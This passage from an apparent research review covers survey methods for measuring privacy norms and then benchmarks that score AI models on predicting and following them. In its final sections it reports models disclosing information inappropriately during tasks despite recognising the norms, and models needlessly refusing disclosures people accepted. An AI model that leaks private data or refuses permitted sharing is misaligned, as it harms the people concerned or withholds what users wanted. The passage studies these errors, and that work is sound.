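In *Did Alice Do Wrong?*, Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues (2025) showed eight vignettes to 262 students at a Canadian university and 48 at a South Korean one. In each, a student named Alice used AI for a programming assignment. The vignettes varied in how much AI-written code she submitted, how well she understood it and when she used the AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that Alice had acted unethically averaged 2.60 in Canada and 1.78 in South Korea.

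The researchers interpret the gap in terms of national cultures. But they also asked whether Alice's conduct would break the rules at the student's own institution. The averages were 2.81 and 1.80, although the policies were the same. Canadian students may have judged Alice more harshly because they thought she was breaking a rule. In that case, students in both countries might agree that one should follow the rules and disagree only about what the rules are. Alternatively, students' disapproval may have led them to assume that a rule existed.

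Differences in how students used the scale are a less likely explanation. Students at both universities gave similar answers when asked whether AI was harming academic integrity and learning. If the Koreans tended to avoid agreeing with statements, they should have agreed less with these too. But the study compared only one university in each country, and the Canadians were taking introductory programming while the Koreans were taking data science courses. The gap may therefore not reflect a difference between the countries.

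A study can also find that populations differ in their baseline ratings but not in the effect of a factor. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that ratings of AI varied substantially among four countries and were highest in Nigeria, but that people's reactions to companion-like behavior did not differ significantly by country. Nigerians might have liked the AI more, or they might have used higher numbers for the same opinion. If they shifted all their ratings by a constant amount, the shift would cancel out when measuring the effect of companion-like behavior, so that effect is easier to compare across countries than the baseline ratings.

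Researchers can find out whether people see the same problem in a scene by asking them. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, had 25,422 people in 90 societies rate 15 kinds of behavior in 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral or flirting at work. Some participants also said whether someone who disapproved would find the behavior vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. These concerns followed similar patterns in societies with more and less individualistic morality. But more individualistic societies were more tolerant of vulgar behavior and less tolerant of behavior that was inconsiderate in a particular situation. This looks more like a difference in values than in how people read the scenes. A survey about Anna could similarly ask whether the problem is her privacy, the manager's power or the lack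 of human review.

### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can correct for differences in scale use with anchoring vignettes, which are fixed descriptions that everyone rates alongside the case of interest. Suppose Ben and Clara rate four actions by Anna's agent from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable):

| What the agent does | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Posts her diagnosis on the company's website | 1 | 2 |
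| Tells her manager the name of the disease | 2 | 3 |
| Tells her manager that she is unwell | 3 | 4 |
| Tells her manager that she is unavailable | 5 | 5 |

The case of interest is naming the disease to the manager, and the other three actions are the anchors. Clara's rating is one point higher than Ben's, but both rated the case between the website and "unwell" anchors. Three anchors define seven possible positions: below the lowest anchor, level with it, between it and the next one, and so on up to above the highest. Ben and Clara both get position 3, so they no longer appear to disagree.

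The correction assumes that each respondent uses the scale in the same way for the anchors and the case of interest, and that all respondents understand each anchor as representing the same level of acceptability. The second assumption is a serious problem for norms, because if Clara is more tolerant of all disclosures, including the anchors, the correction removes a real difference in values. The correction works better when the anchors measure something less contested, such as how much a message reveals, or when researchers have independent reasons to expect agreement about them.

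Anchoring also discards the neutral point. Position 3 shows that naming the disease is worse than saying Anna is unwell, but not whether it is acceptable. Converting each person's ratings to ranks, which Dong and colleagues mention as a way to study differences in scale use, has the same problem. Researchers who use either method therefore need to keep the original ratings too, or add a yes/no question. Asking people to choose between options avoids numbers. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia read a medical, financial or educational vignette and made 11 choices between pairs of AI systems. But choices, like ranks, don't show whether people find either option acceptable.

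### Whether a question means the same in another language

Translators usually check a questionnaire by having someone translate it back into the original language, as Dong and colleagues did. This catches obvious mistakes, but a correct translation of "acceptable" can still be a stronger or weaker word than the original. Statistical tests of measurement invariance look for such differences. They assume that a person's answer to each question is roughly

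answer = ν + λ × attitude + error

where λ is how strongly the question reflects the attitude and ν is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero. The tests proceed in three steps:

1. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every country.
2. Metric invariance means that λ is also the same, so researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things.
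3. Scalar invariance means that ν is the same too, so researchers can compare averages.

Jungherr and colleagues translated their questions from German and ran these tests. Scalar invariance held only when they treated lethal and non-lethal uses as separate attitudes. Their data therefore support comparing countries' average support for lethal uses, but not their averages on the single score combining all six uses. The 4.8 percent country share comes from that single score, so it may partly reflect questions that work differently across countries.

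The tests can't detect a translated word that is harsher in every question, because all the answers shift together, as they would in a stricter population. The tests also need several questions about the same attitude, while most factorial surveys have one question per vignette. A researcher could ask about the same vignette in several ways, or randomly assign bilingual people to one language or the other. Pictures could also serve as a check. Awad and colleagues found the same three clusters among visitors who had looked at the drawings without opening the written descriptions.

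### When to report a norm and when to report a split

A norm is shared within a group, so an average alone doesn't establish one. Eriksson and colleagues define a society's norm as its average rating, which is convenient for comparing 90 societies but can hide disagreement within a society. Before calling an average a norm, a researcher should check that a large majority falls on the same side, that people tend to give the same answers when asked again, and that there is also a majority on that side within the groups the conduct affects.

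Suppose 60 percent of a population use AI agents and 40 percent do not. These invented results would support different conclusions:

| Overall approval | People who repeat their answer | Approval among users | Approval among non-users | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 92% | 87% | A norm that accepts the disclosure |
| 60% | 95% | 62% | 57% | A lasting split |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 60% | No settled view |
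| 60% | 93% | 90% | 15% | A different norm in each group |

No formula determines how large a majority has to be. The researcher should set the threshold before seeing the results and publish the full distribution of responses, so that a developer who needs wider agreement for a riskier disclosure can apply a higher threshold. If people were asked only once, the researcher should report a 60 percent result as a split and state that its stability is unknown.

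Comparing groups takes larger samples than estimating each group's view. With 384 people per group, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for each group's estimate but about 7 for the difference between two groups. Reducing the latter to 5 takes about 768 people per group. A yes/no question put to 48 people, the number of Korean students in Harrington and colleagues' study, would have a margin of 14 points. The everyday norms study had an average of about 54 ratings for each combination of behavior, situation and society, and in some cases only one.

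The samples also have to be comparable. More than half of the participants in the everyday norms study were students, and the share who passed its attention check varied greatly between societies. If one country's sample consists of students and another's of office workers, differences between the countries are mixed with differences between the occupations, and larger samples will not separate them. Researchers should decide in advance which groups to compare. Someone who tests 20 differences at the usual 5 percent level can expect one to look significant by chance even if none exists.

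Partial pooling can hide the norm of a small group, just as it can hide the norm for an exceptional context. If 15 percent of a small minority accept a disclosure that 80 percent of everyone else accept, the pooled estimate could make the minority look more tolerant than it is. If Anna works in Toronto and her manager works in Seoul, the researcher needs adequate samples from both cities, because an agent that follows only one city's norm may offend someone in the other.

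## Testing whether answers last and match behavior

A 60 percent majority is a weaker guide if many of its members would answer differently next week. Stability is how often people give the same answer when they see the same vignette again later. Researchers have measured it for life-or-death dilemmas, but apparently not yet for judgments about AI agents.

### The same choices in ten sessions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictitious patients should receive the only available kidney. In the first study, the patients differed in how much life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many serious crimes they had committed. In the second study, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.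 Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks.

Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers chose three to be easy and three to be hard. They swapped the patients' sides and reordered the features so that participants would be less likely to recognize a pair. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out. The results cover those who gave at least half of the 600 answers, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

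For each repeated pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who chose the same patient in eight of ten sessions was 80 percent stable. The measure can't fall below 50 percent.

People hardly ever changed their answers to the easy pairs, for which average stability was at least 99 percent. For the hard pairs in the second study, it was 86 to 88 percent. Only one of the supposedly hard pairs in the first study really divided people, and its stability was 90 percent. The paper's abstract reports that people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18 percent of the time, but the figures for individual pairs range only from about 10 to 14 percent. In the second study, 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

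Misclicks don't explain the changes, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Haste doesn't seem to explain them either, because answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer. For one hard pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answers.

Difficulty is a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On the hard pairs, participants' answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The weights came partly from the same repeated answers, which may have inflated the correlation. The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. The patients in one easy pair differed on all five features,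 as in the hard pairs, but answers to that pair were 99 percent stable.

People may also change their answers because they are indifferent. Someone who finds "Anna is unwell" and "Anna is unavailable" equally good replies might pick either on a given day without changing their standards. Asking them to rate each reply would show this indifference, whereas a forced choice can make them look inconsistent.

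The researchers also trained a statistical model on each session and used it to predict the participant's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80 percent of the pairs. When the researchers replaced the real answers with ones that followed a fixed rule, agreement was 88 percent, so much of the disagreement came from training each model on so few answers. They take the remaining disagreement as evidence that people decide differently from one session to the next, but random errors in single answers would also lower agreement.

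Models of different people matched on about 74 percent of the pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person. But the models of different people were more reliable because they were trained on all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person were trained on one session each. The comparison therefore probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers.

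### What 86 percent stability means for a single survey

A stability of 86 percent does not mean that 86 percent of people would give the same answer in two sessions. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, which has a probability of

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

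so about 76 percent of people would repeat their answer. Real participants were not all alike. Their stability had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and such differences raise the expected agreement by twice the variance, or 2 × 0.14² ≈ 0.04. That brings it to about 80 percent. On an evenly divided question, noise would then account for about 40 percent of the variance in a one-time survey.

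Noise also makes majorities look smaller than they are. If 70 percent of people usually accept a disclosure and everyone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, a survey will find

0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14 ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent approval. Asking more people doesn't correct this, because the error always pulls the result towards an even split. Asking the same people several times does, since their usual answers become visible.

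### Dilemmas judged a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people, nearly all in the UK, judged six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. They rated each action from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), and again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make people less likely to remember the stories.

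About half of the ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those that crossed made large moves, averaging 3.6 points, and the share that crossed ranged from 8 to 20 percent depending on the dilemma. Few people changed sides on most of the dilemmas, but 54 percent did so on at least one. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, similar to other researchers' results for questionnaires about morality. If judgments about AI agents change as often, roughly one in seven people would switch between approving and disapproving of a contested disclosure within a week.

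Participants might have changed sides because they had reconsidered the dilemmas. To find out, the researchers invited them back for a third session, and 241 gave usable answers. Those who had changed sides between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of changing sides again. Only 16 percent of participants reported changing their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and this group accounted for about 19 percent of the changes between the first two sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that most of the changes were not reasoned.

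The third session allows a sharper test of whether switched answers reflect random variation or a lasting change of mind. If a person's yes/no answers vary at random around a fixed tendency, someone who switched between the first two sessions has a 50 percent chance of switching back in the third. This holds whichever answer they usually give, because their second answer is equally likely to be the usual one or the unusual one. After a lasting change of mind, the chance is close to zero. The published odds, combined with an overall reversal rate of 12 percent, imply that very roughly a third of the switchers switched back. That would mean a good deal of noise, but also some changes that lasted at least a week.

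### Order and wording

People may also answer differently because the question is presented differently. The kidney experiments changed the layout between sessions, so their estimates of instability include any effect of order. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed each person the dilemmas in the same order both times and still found many reversals, so changes in order can't be the whole explanation.

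Earlier vignettes can influence later judgments, as the implausible cases seem to have done in the income survey by Auspurg and colleagues. Wording can also affect answers, and may explain part of the drop in support for equal treatment between Bigman and Gray's two surveys on driverless cars.

Some changes in wording describe a morally relevant difference, such as giving versus taking in Krupka and Weber's dictator games. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which changes should not affect answers. For example, a vignette should get the same answer whether it says "Her manager asks why she missed the call" or "Her manager asks for the reason she missed the call."

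A researcher can separate the effect of time from the effect of wording and order by giving half of the returning respondents the same vignettes and the other half a reworded but equivalent version in a new order. If 85 percent of the first half repeat their answers and 75 percent of the second half do, the new wording and order account for the 10-point difference. A norm that depends on such details is too unstable for an agent to rely on, even if the sample is large.

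### When the norm itself changes

Noise moves people in both directions, whereas a change in a norm moves more of them one way than the other. Suppose 400 people judge twice, a year apart, whether Anna's agent may name her disease to her manager:

| | Switch to accepting | Switch to rejecting | Approval at first | Approval a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 40 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| A changing norm | 64 | 16 | 50% | 62% |

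In both cases 80 people switch, so stability is 80 percent and can't show whether the norm has changed. The researcher has to look at the net movement, which is easier to detect by returning to the same people. The margin of error for the 12-point rise is about 4 points, compared with about 7 with a new sample of 400 the second time.

The COVID-19 pandemic made it possible to test whether vignette answers last. Gerdon, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Individual Acceptance of Using Health Data for Private and Public Benefit*, ran a vignette survey in Germany in July 2019 and repeated it in spring 2020, during the pandemic's first peak. Across 3,502 respondents, acceptance of using health data to fight an infectious disease outbreak rose notably, while acceptance in several other scenarios barely changed.

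The other scenarios make the result convincing, because acceptance should have risen in every scenario if people had merely become more trusting or started to use the answer scale differently. The researchers could compare the change for health data with the change for other data over the same months. *Challenges of Data-Driven Technologies for Social Inequality and Privacy* (Gerdon, 2024) reports that 627 people answered in both years, so the researchers could also check for a shift among the same individuals.

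The rise fits Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, but it has two possible explanations. Germans may have started accepting a use of data they had previously rejected. Or they may have always believed that a serious emergency justifies sharing health data, and pictured a more serious one when they read the same vignette in 2020. In that case, the underlying norm stayed the same, and acceptance could fall again once the danger passed. A survey could distinguish these explanations by varying the severity of the outbreak.

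Judgments about agents could shift in the same way. After a widely reported case of an office assistant revealing an employee's illness, people might become stricter about messages to managers but remain relaxed about restaurant bookings. A survey that repeated only the vignettes about managers couldn't show whether people had changed their minds about disclosures to managers or about agents in general.

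### How often to repeat a survey

Boerstler and colleagues consider a single session enough when the right answer is clear to most people, or when 80 to 90 percent stability is acceptable. They recommend repeating difficult questions that have serious consequences. A researcher could probably ask just once about telling a client Anna's diagnosis out of curiosity, but should ask more than once about telling her manager.

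To measure noise, the gap between surveys must be long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that the norm is unlikely to change. A week or two is a reasonable compromise. Not everyone has to return, since about 250 people are enough to estimate a repeat rate of 80 percent to within 5 percentage points. Those who return may be more careful than those who don't, so the researcher should compare the two groups' first answers.

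Tracking changes in the norm takes longer intervals, and no fixed schedule will suit every topic. *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) surveyed people in Germany, Spain and the UK in December 2022 and again in May 2023, because privacy attitudes may change as public issues become more prominent. For agents, repeating a core set of vignettes every year seems sensible while the technology is changing quickly, with an extra round after a new law, a scandal or a major change in what agents can do. Each round should include returning respondents, to track who has changed, and new respondents, to check whether having taken the survey before affects people's answers.

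### Comparing answers with conduct

Answers that never change may still predict people's behavior poorly. Behavioral validity is how well survey answers match what people do in comparable real situations. A survey can correctly estimate the level of a behavior, such as the share of employers who invite an applicant, or the effect of a factor, such as how much a foreign name lowers that share.

Swiss citizenship referendums allow an unusually close comparison between survey answers and real votes. Until 2003, some municipalities held referendums on immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed similar descriptions of invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities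 in 2014. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of five survey formats and compared 21 effects, such as the effect of coming from Turkey rather than the Netherlands, with those in the real votes. They also tested one of the formats on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

| Format | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
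| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, choosing one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| Two in a table, choosing one (university sample) | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best format reproduced this penalty almost exactly. Respondents who read about one applicant at a time in a paragraph showed no significant penalty, although that format looked most like the leaflets. The paragraph format's average error was still only 4 points because most of the other real effects were close to zero, so a format can have a low average error and still miss the most important factor.

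Hainmueller and colleagues think comparing two applicants made respondents pay more attention. Respondents who saw pairs spent about 60 percent more time on the task but didn't complain more about its length or difficulty, and fewer accepted every applicant. This is a reason to test showing Anna's vignettes in pairs, with a separate rating for each. However, pairs make the varied details more conspicuous than they would be in real life.

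Even the best format predicted that only about 21 percent of the actual applicants would be rejected, whereas voters had rejected 37 percent. The ten years between the votes and the survey may have contributed to this gap, although other polls suggest that attitudes towards immigration were fairly stable.

### Emails, job applications and data

Petzold and Wolbring compared intentions with behavior in an experiment reported in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* They randomly divided 280 students at the University of Mannheim into two equal groups. One group received an email, apparently sent to them by mistake, telling someone else that he had won a scholarship and had a month to accept it. The other group saw a picture of the email and rated how likely they would be to point out the mistake.

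In the survey group, 66.5 percent gave the highest rating, meaning they would definitely reply, but only 37.9 percent of those sent the email replied. Some of the others may never have seen it, for instance because of a spam filter. The same details mattered in both groups. People were more likely to help, or to say they would, when the scholarship was worth €897 a month than when it was worth €100. Whether the name was German or Arabic made no significant difference in either group.

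With only 140 people, the experiment was too small to show precisely how closely the survey matched real behavior. The larger scholarship raised the rate of real replies by about 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 38. The effect had the same direction in the survey as in real life, but its size may have differed.

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, ran a much larger test and found that survey answers matched behavior poorly. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to a survey, and 480 of them judged eight similar applicants each. The profiles included a short cover letter, a résumé and a school certificate, which made them much more realistic than an ordinary vignette.

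When employers thought the applications were real, applicants with Turkish names were 7 percentage points less likely to get an invitation than applicants with German names, but in the survey the names made no difference. The survey was no more accurate about dropping out of college, a less sensitive characteristic, which lowered the chance of an invitation by 5 percentage points in the survey but made no significant difference to real invitations.

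The levels, by contrast, were fairly close. Employers invited 54 percent of the applicants they believed to be real and 59 percent of those in the survey, though the survey also included applicants with lower school qualifications. The Swiss and Mannheim surveys, however, were better at identifying which details mattered than at predicting levels. Researchers therefore can't assume that a survey that gets the levels wrong will still get the effects right, or the reverse.

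Forster and Neugebauer tested whether survey answers matched behavior better among employers who seemed least inclined to give respectable answers, and then among those who took the most time to answer. The match didn't improve in either case. It also didn't improve when they restricted the real applications to employers who later took the survey, so the low response rate of 16 percent doesn't explain the mismatch.

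A test on data sharing is closer to the subject of AI agents. In a 2022 survey in Hungary, people rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to donate their social media data to researchers under various conditions. Nine months later, the same people received a real request (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025, *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*). Of the 769 who were eligible, 62 percent consented and 21 percent completed the donation.

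Stated willingness to donate data correlated only moderately with actual donation, at 0.28. Of the people who gave the highest willingness rating, 35 percent donated their data, compared with 8 percent of those who gave the lowest. The characteristics that predicted willingness also differed from those that predicted donation. People who scored high on openness, a personality trait, were more willing in the survey but no more likely to donate. Education made no difference to willingness, but the predicted donation rate rose from under 10 percent for the least educated to over 30 percent for university graduates.

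Donating took a lot of work, because people had to download their files from Facebook and Google and upload them again. This may explain why education mattered. Some people may have wanted to donate but given up. The long gap and the fuller information in the real request may also have weakened the match between answers and behavior. Kmetty and Stefkovics did not test whether conditions such as a higher payment had the same effect in the survey as in real life, which is the most important comparison for a factorial survey.

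### Why some surveys predict conduct better than others

In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold review 16 comparisons of this kind and propose that the results depend on social norms and on how much the act demands of people. When an act demands little, or when no strong norm applies, surveys often identify the right influences even if they overstate how many people will act. When a strong norm applies and following it is demanding, surveys tend to get both wrong, because respondents can endorse the norm without making the sacrifice it requires.

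This theory fits most of the evidence. Replying to a misdirected email takes a minute, and a Swiss voter could reject an applicant in secret without personal consequences. An employer who invites an applicant gives up time, and discrimination is illegal and widely condemned. But the theory doesn't easily explain why Forster and Neugebauer's survey also failed to match how employers treated applicants who had dropped out of college, which employers can hold against an applicant without embarrassment. It also doesn't explain why one Swiss survey format found the penalty for Turkish applicants and another missed it, so respondents' attention seems to matter too.

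Employers may also not know how they decide. Someone who sorts real applications quickly between other tasks could favor familiar names without noticing, then judge the same profiles more evenly in a survey. Their survey answers would then differ from their hiring behavior even if every answer was honest.

The theory predicts that surveys will be least accurate about colleagues' disclosures when those colleagues have something to lose by being discreet. A worker may truthfully say they disapprove of gossip about Anna's illness, but still disclose it when a manager presses for an explanation.

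### What a gap shows about a norm

Participants in these studies made a hypothetical decision or predicted their own conduct. Respondents to a survey of norms instead judge what conduct is acceptable, and people often break norms they hold. The students who ignored the misdirected email may well have agreed that they should have replied. An employer may sincerely believe that names should not count and still pass over applicants with Turkish names. In that case, the survey result, in which names made no difference, reflects the employer's norm better than the real invitations do.

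A close match with behavior can mislead for the same reason. The best Swiss format was accurate because its respondents discriminated by origin as much as the voters had, although the Swiss constitution forbids such discrimination. The format was a good measure of how people decide, but anyone who treated the result as a norm would have to show that the respondents also considered the discrimination proper.

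This distinction matters especially for an AI agent, because many of the reasons people fall short of their norms don't apply to it. An agent isn't too busy to answer a misdirected email, and it doesn't need to pass on gossip to make friends. An agent that copied office workers' behavior would also copy their lapses. Forster and Neugebauer recommend continuing to use factorial surveys to study beliefs, attitudes and normative judgments, which is what researchers developed them for.

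Still, this defense can't excuse every gap between answers and behavior, because then no evidence could count against a survey. Respondents may claim to hold a norm because it sounds respectable. Suppose 80 percent of Anna's colleagues say it is unacceptable to tell her manager what disease she has. If they later see an agent do it, and none of them objects, thinks less of the agent or feels a need to excuse it, their answers probably did not express a norm. People's reactions to violations are therefore a better test of their answers than how often they commit violations themselves.

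### Better benchmarks

Complaints are the easiest reaction to count. If a survey finds that 90 percent of people accept telling a doctor about Anna's illness to arrange treatment and 30 percent accept telling her manager to reschedule a call, messages like the one to her manager should lead to more complaints. The comparison should use complaints per thousand messages, because an office agent writes to managers far more often than to doctors. People also can't object to a message they don't know about. Sending the user a copy of every reply would make the two contexts more comparable, but an employee might still be afraid to complain about something her manager was told.

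Sanctions are reactions that penalize whoever broke the norm. A user might take away the agent's access to her email, or a company might stop using it. In an experiment, researchers could give each participant a small sum, show a message an agent had sent, and let the participant spend some of the money to reduce a payment to the agent's developer. Because punishing costs the participant money, it is stronger evidence of disapproval than a survey answer. But people may forgive a message they consider wrong. Some would also punish any AI, so other participants should see the same message from a human assistant for comparison.

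Judgments of events that respondents witnessed come closest to what a vignette measures. Researchers could first survey the staff of a company that uses agents. Over the following months, they could draw real messages at random from the agents' records and ask the sender, the recipient and the person each message concerned whether it was appropriate. Random sampling matters because people asked to recall examples will mostly remember upsetting ones. The researchers should ask soon after each message, before a manager's kind or unkind response influences the judgment.

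The comparison has to allow for inconsistency in people's answers. If only 80 percent of people give the same answer when they judge a vignette twice, we shouldn't expect their answers about a vignette and a closely matching real message to agree much more often than that. Agreement of 78 percent would then be a good result, while 60 percent would suggest that people judge real messages differently from vignettes.

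Researchers can't ethically have an agent reveal real diagnoses to see who objects. They could start with harmless disclosures, such as telling a colleague that someone is stuck in traffic, and study sensitive disclosures only from existing records, with the consent of the people concerned. People who consent may mind disclosure less than others, so this benchmark will probably understate how many people object.

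## Turning survey norms into tests of AI systems

Like people, AI systems can act inconsistently with their answers. A system may correctly predict that most people would object to a disclosure and then disclose the information anyway. Researchers therefore need separate tests of how well a system predicts people's norms and how it acts.

For either kind, researchers choose the contexts, set the target (the answer or distribution of answers they will score the system against), hold some contexts back, and then calculate a score.

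A system that ignores context can still score well if most of the test contexts call for the same response. In the invented results for Anna's eight contexts, most people reject naming her disease in five, so an agent that never names it would match the majority in 62.5 percent of contexts. The test therefore needs enough contexts where people want the information shared, and researchers should report what a system would score by always disclosing or never disclosing. Contexts without a settled view have no right answer to match, but researchers can use them to test whether an agent asks Anna before it replies.

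The target can take three forms. Suppose Anna's agent names the disease to her manager for the sake of treatment, which 20 percent of people accept:

| Target | Correct prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | "Not acceptable" | Share of contexts where the system matches the majority |
| Distribution | 20 percent accept | Distance between predicted and observed shares |
| Individual answer | Each respondent's own yes or no | Share of answers the system predicts correctly |

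Scoring a system against the majority answer can miss serious errors. A system that had learned only the main effects would get the direction of purpose's effect wrong when the manager asks. It would still get a perfect score, because its predictions for all eight contexts fall on the correct side of 50 percent. Comparing the predicted and observed shares would reveal the mistake.

Individual answers are a suitable target when a decision mainly affects the person who gave them. If Anna doesn't mind her manager knowing about her colitis, her agent can take that into account. But if she doesn't mind telling people about a friend's divorce, the agent still has to consider the friend.

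The target also needs to be based on enough survey answers. If 60 percent of a population accept a disclosure, most people in a random sample of five will reject it about a third of the time. A system that correctly predicted the population's view would then lose points.

Holding contexts back shows whether a system can apply norms to situations it hasn't seen. Researchers should hold back whole contexts, including any reworded versions, rather than a random selection of answers. Otherwise, the system may have seen other people's answers to the same vignette and can repeat the most common one. Exceptions to the general pattern are the most informative cases to hold back. Some vignettes should also stay unpublished, because published ones can end up in the training data of later models.

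### ConfAIde and PrivacyLens

Two earlier tests introduced much of this approach. One of them, ConfAIde (2023), had six language models judge whether flows of information were appropriate. It also found that the models often disclosed information inappropriately in their own responses.

PrivacyLens, from 2024, added a test of how models act. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes the test as following a single agent that uses tools to carry out a user's requests. Models that recognized a privacy norm when asked about it could still violate it while doing a task.

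PrivacyLens took its situations from regulations, research literature and crowdsourcing. Because the situations all involve violations, the test can find leaks but doesn't show whether an agent shares information when it should. It also doesn't measure how much people disagree about a situation.

### Predicting one person's answers

*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 169 people about nine versions of each message and used their individual answers as the target in a test. Participants accepted 49.9 percent of the messages overall, and 29 percent of those that named the person and gave full detail. Treating every message as a violation would clearly have predicted their answers poorly, although being comfortable with a message is not the same as holding a norm that permits it.

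Each of 12 models received up to six scenarios that a participant had already judged. The models then predicted the participant's nine yes/no answers in a new scenario. There were 636 such predictions, covering two to four held-out scenarios per participant.

To find out which information helped, the researchers presented the past scenarios in three ways. One included the full text of each scenario and message. Another replaced the text with labels for how detailed and identifiable each message was, and the third gave only the yes/no answers. The new scenario always appeared in full. These were the percentages of correct predictions for six of the models, with six past scenarios where there was a history:

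| Model | No history | Answers only | Answers and labels | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.87 | 65.86 | 68.69 | 72.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.57 | 66.64 | 69.41 | 71.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.70 | 61.77 | 66.18 | 68.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.85 | 63.02 | 67.04 | 68.10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.57 | 56.61 | 62.97 | 63.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.34 | 51.88 | 58.50 | 57.77 |

Full text helped the stronger models most, which suggests that they used the meaning of the scenarios. Several smaller models did as well or better with labels alone. A short history was enough for most of the gain. GPT-5.4 scored 65.37 percent with one past scenario and 71.07 percent with four. The small gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is weak evidence of which is better, because only GPT-5.4 ran with extended reasoning.

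Guo and colleagues compare these scores with always saying yes, always saying no and guessing, each of which is right about half the time. Their published acceptance rates allow a harder comparison, with a fixed rule that accepts all anonymous messages, accepts partly identifiable ones unless they are very detailed, and rejects everything else. This rule would match about 62.4 percent of all the participants' answers. No model did better than that without a history, and four of the 12 did worse even with six past scenarios in full. The rule's advantage from being based on the answers it predicts is small, because there are 14,850 answers and only nine kinds of message.

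Some of the models' gain from the history may therefore have come from learning how participants in general reacted to names and detail. The best models scored about 72 percent, far enough above the rule to suggest that they also learned something about the individual or the situation.

### Two kinds of error

A wrong prediction can lead an agent to disclose something its user would have kept back, or to withhold something the user would have shared. A single accuracy score treats these errors as equal. The table shows unwanted disclosures as a percentage of the messages people rejected, and needless refusals as a percentage of the messages they accepted. The first figure in each pair is without a history and the second is with six past scenarios in full:

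| Message | Model | Unwanted disclosures | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, general | GPT-5.4 | 80 → 57 | 15 → 13 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 → 66 | 27 → 10 |
| Partly identifiable, very detailed | GPT-5.4 | 3 → 22 | 93 → 48 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 → 24 | 58 → 44 |
| Fully identifiable, very detailed | GPT-5.4 | 2 → 10 | 91 → 55 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 → 7 | 70 → 59 |

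Without a history, GPT-5.4 predicted that people would reject almost every very detailed message that even partly identified someone. The history made GPT-5.4 less strict, which improved its accuracy but produced more unwanted disclosures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that reduced both errors for all nine kinds of message, while Qwen3.5-9B did not reduce both for any of them.

Whether GPT-5.4 improved depends on how bad an unwanted disclosure is compared with a needless refusal. Out of 100 answers about fully identifiable, very detailed messages, about 71 are rejections and 29 are acceptances. With the history, GPT-5.4 would make between five and six more unwanted disclosures and between ten and eleven fewer needless refusals. If an unwanted disclosure is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal, GPT-5.4 is worse with the history for these messages, even though it is more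 accurate. Researchers should decide how to weigh the two errors before they see the results, or report them separately.

Some of the errors also raise the question of whether an agent should follow the individual's answer at all. In one scenario, a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. A participant in the role of the coach had accepted all nine versions of the message. GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted nine refusals, and its explanation was that the participant was stricter when a professional duty of confidentiality applied. But an agent that withheld the information would arguably have treated the athlete better than one that followed the coach's wishes.

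### How high a score can go

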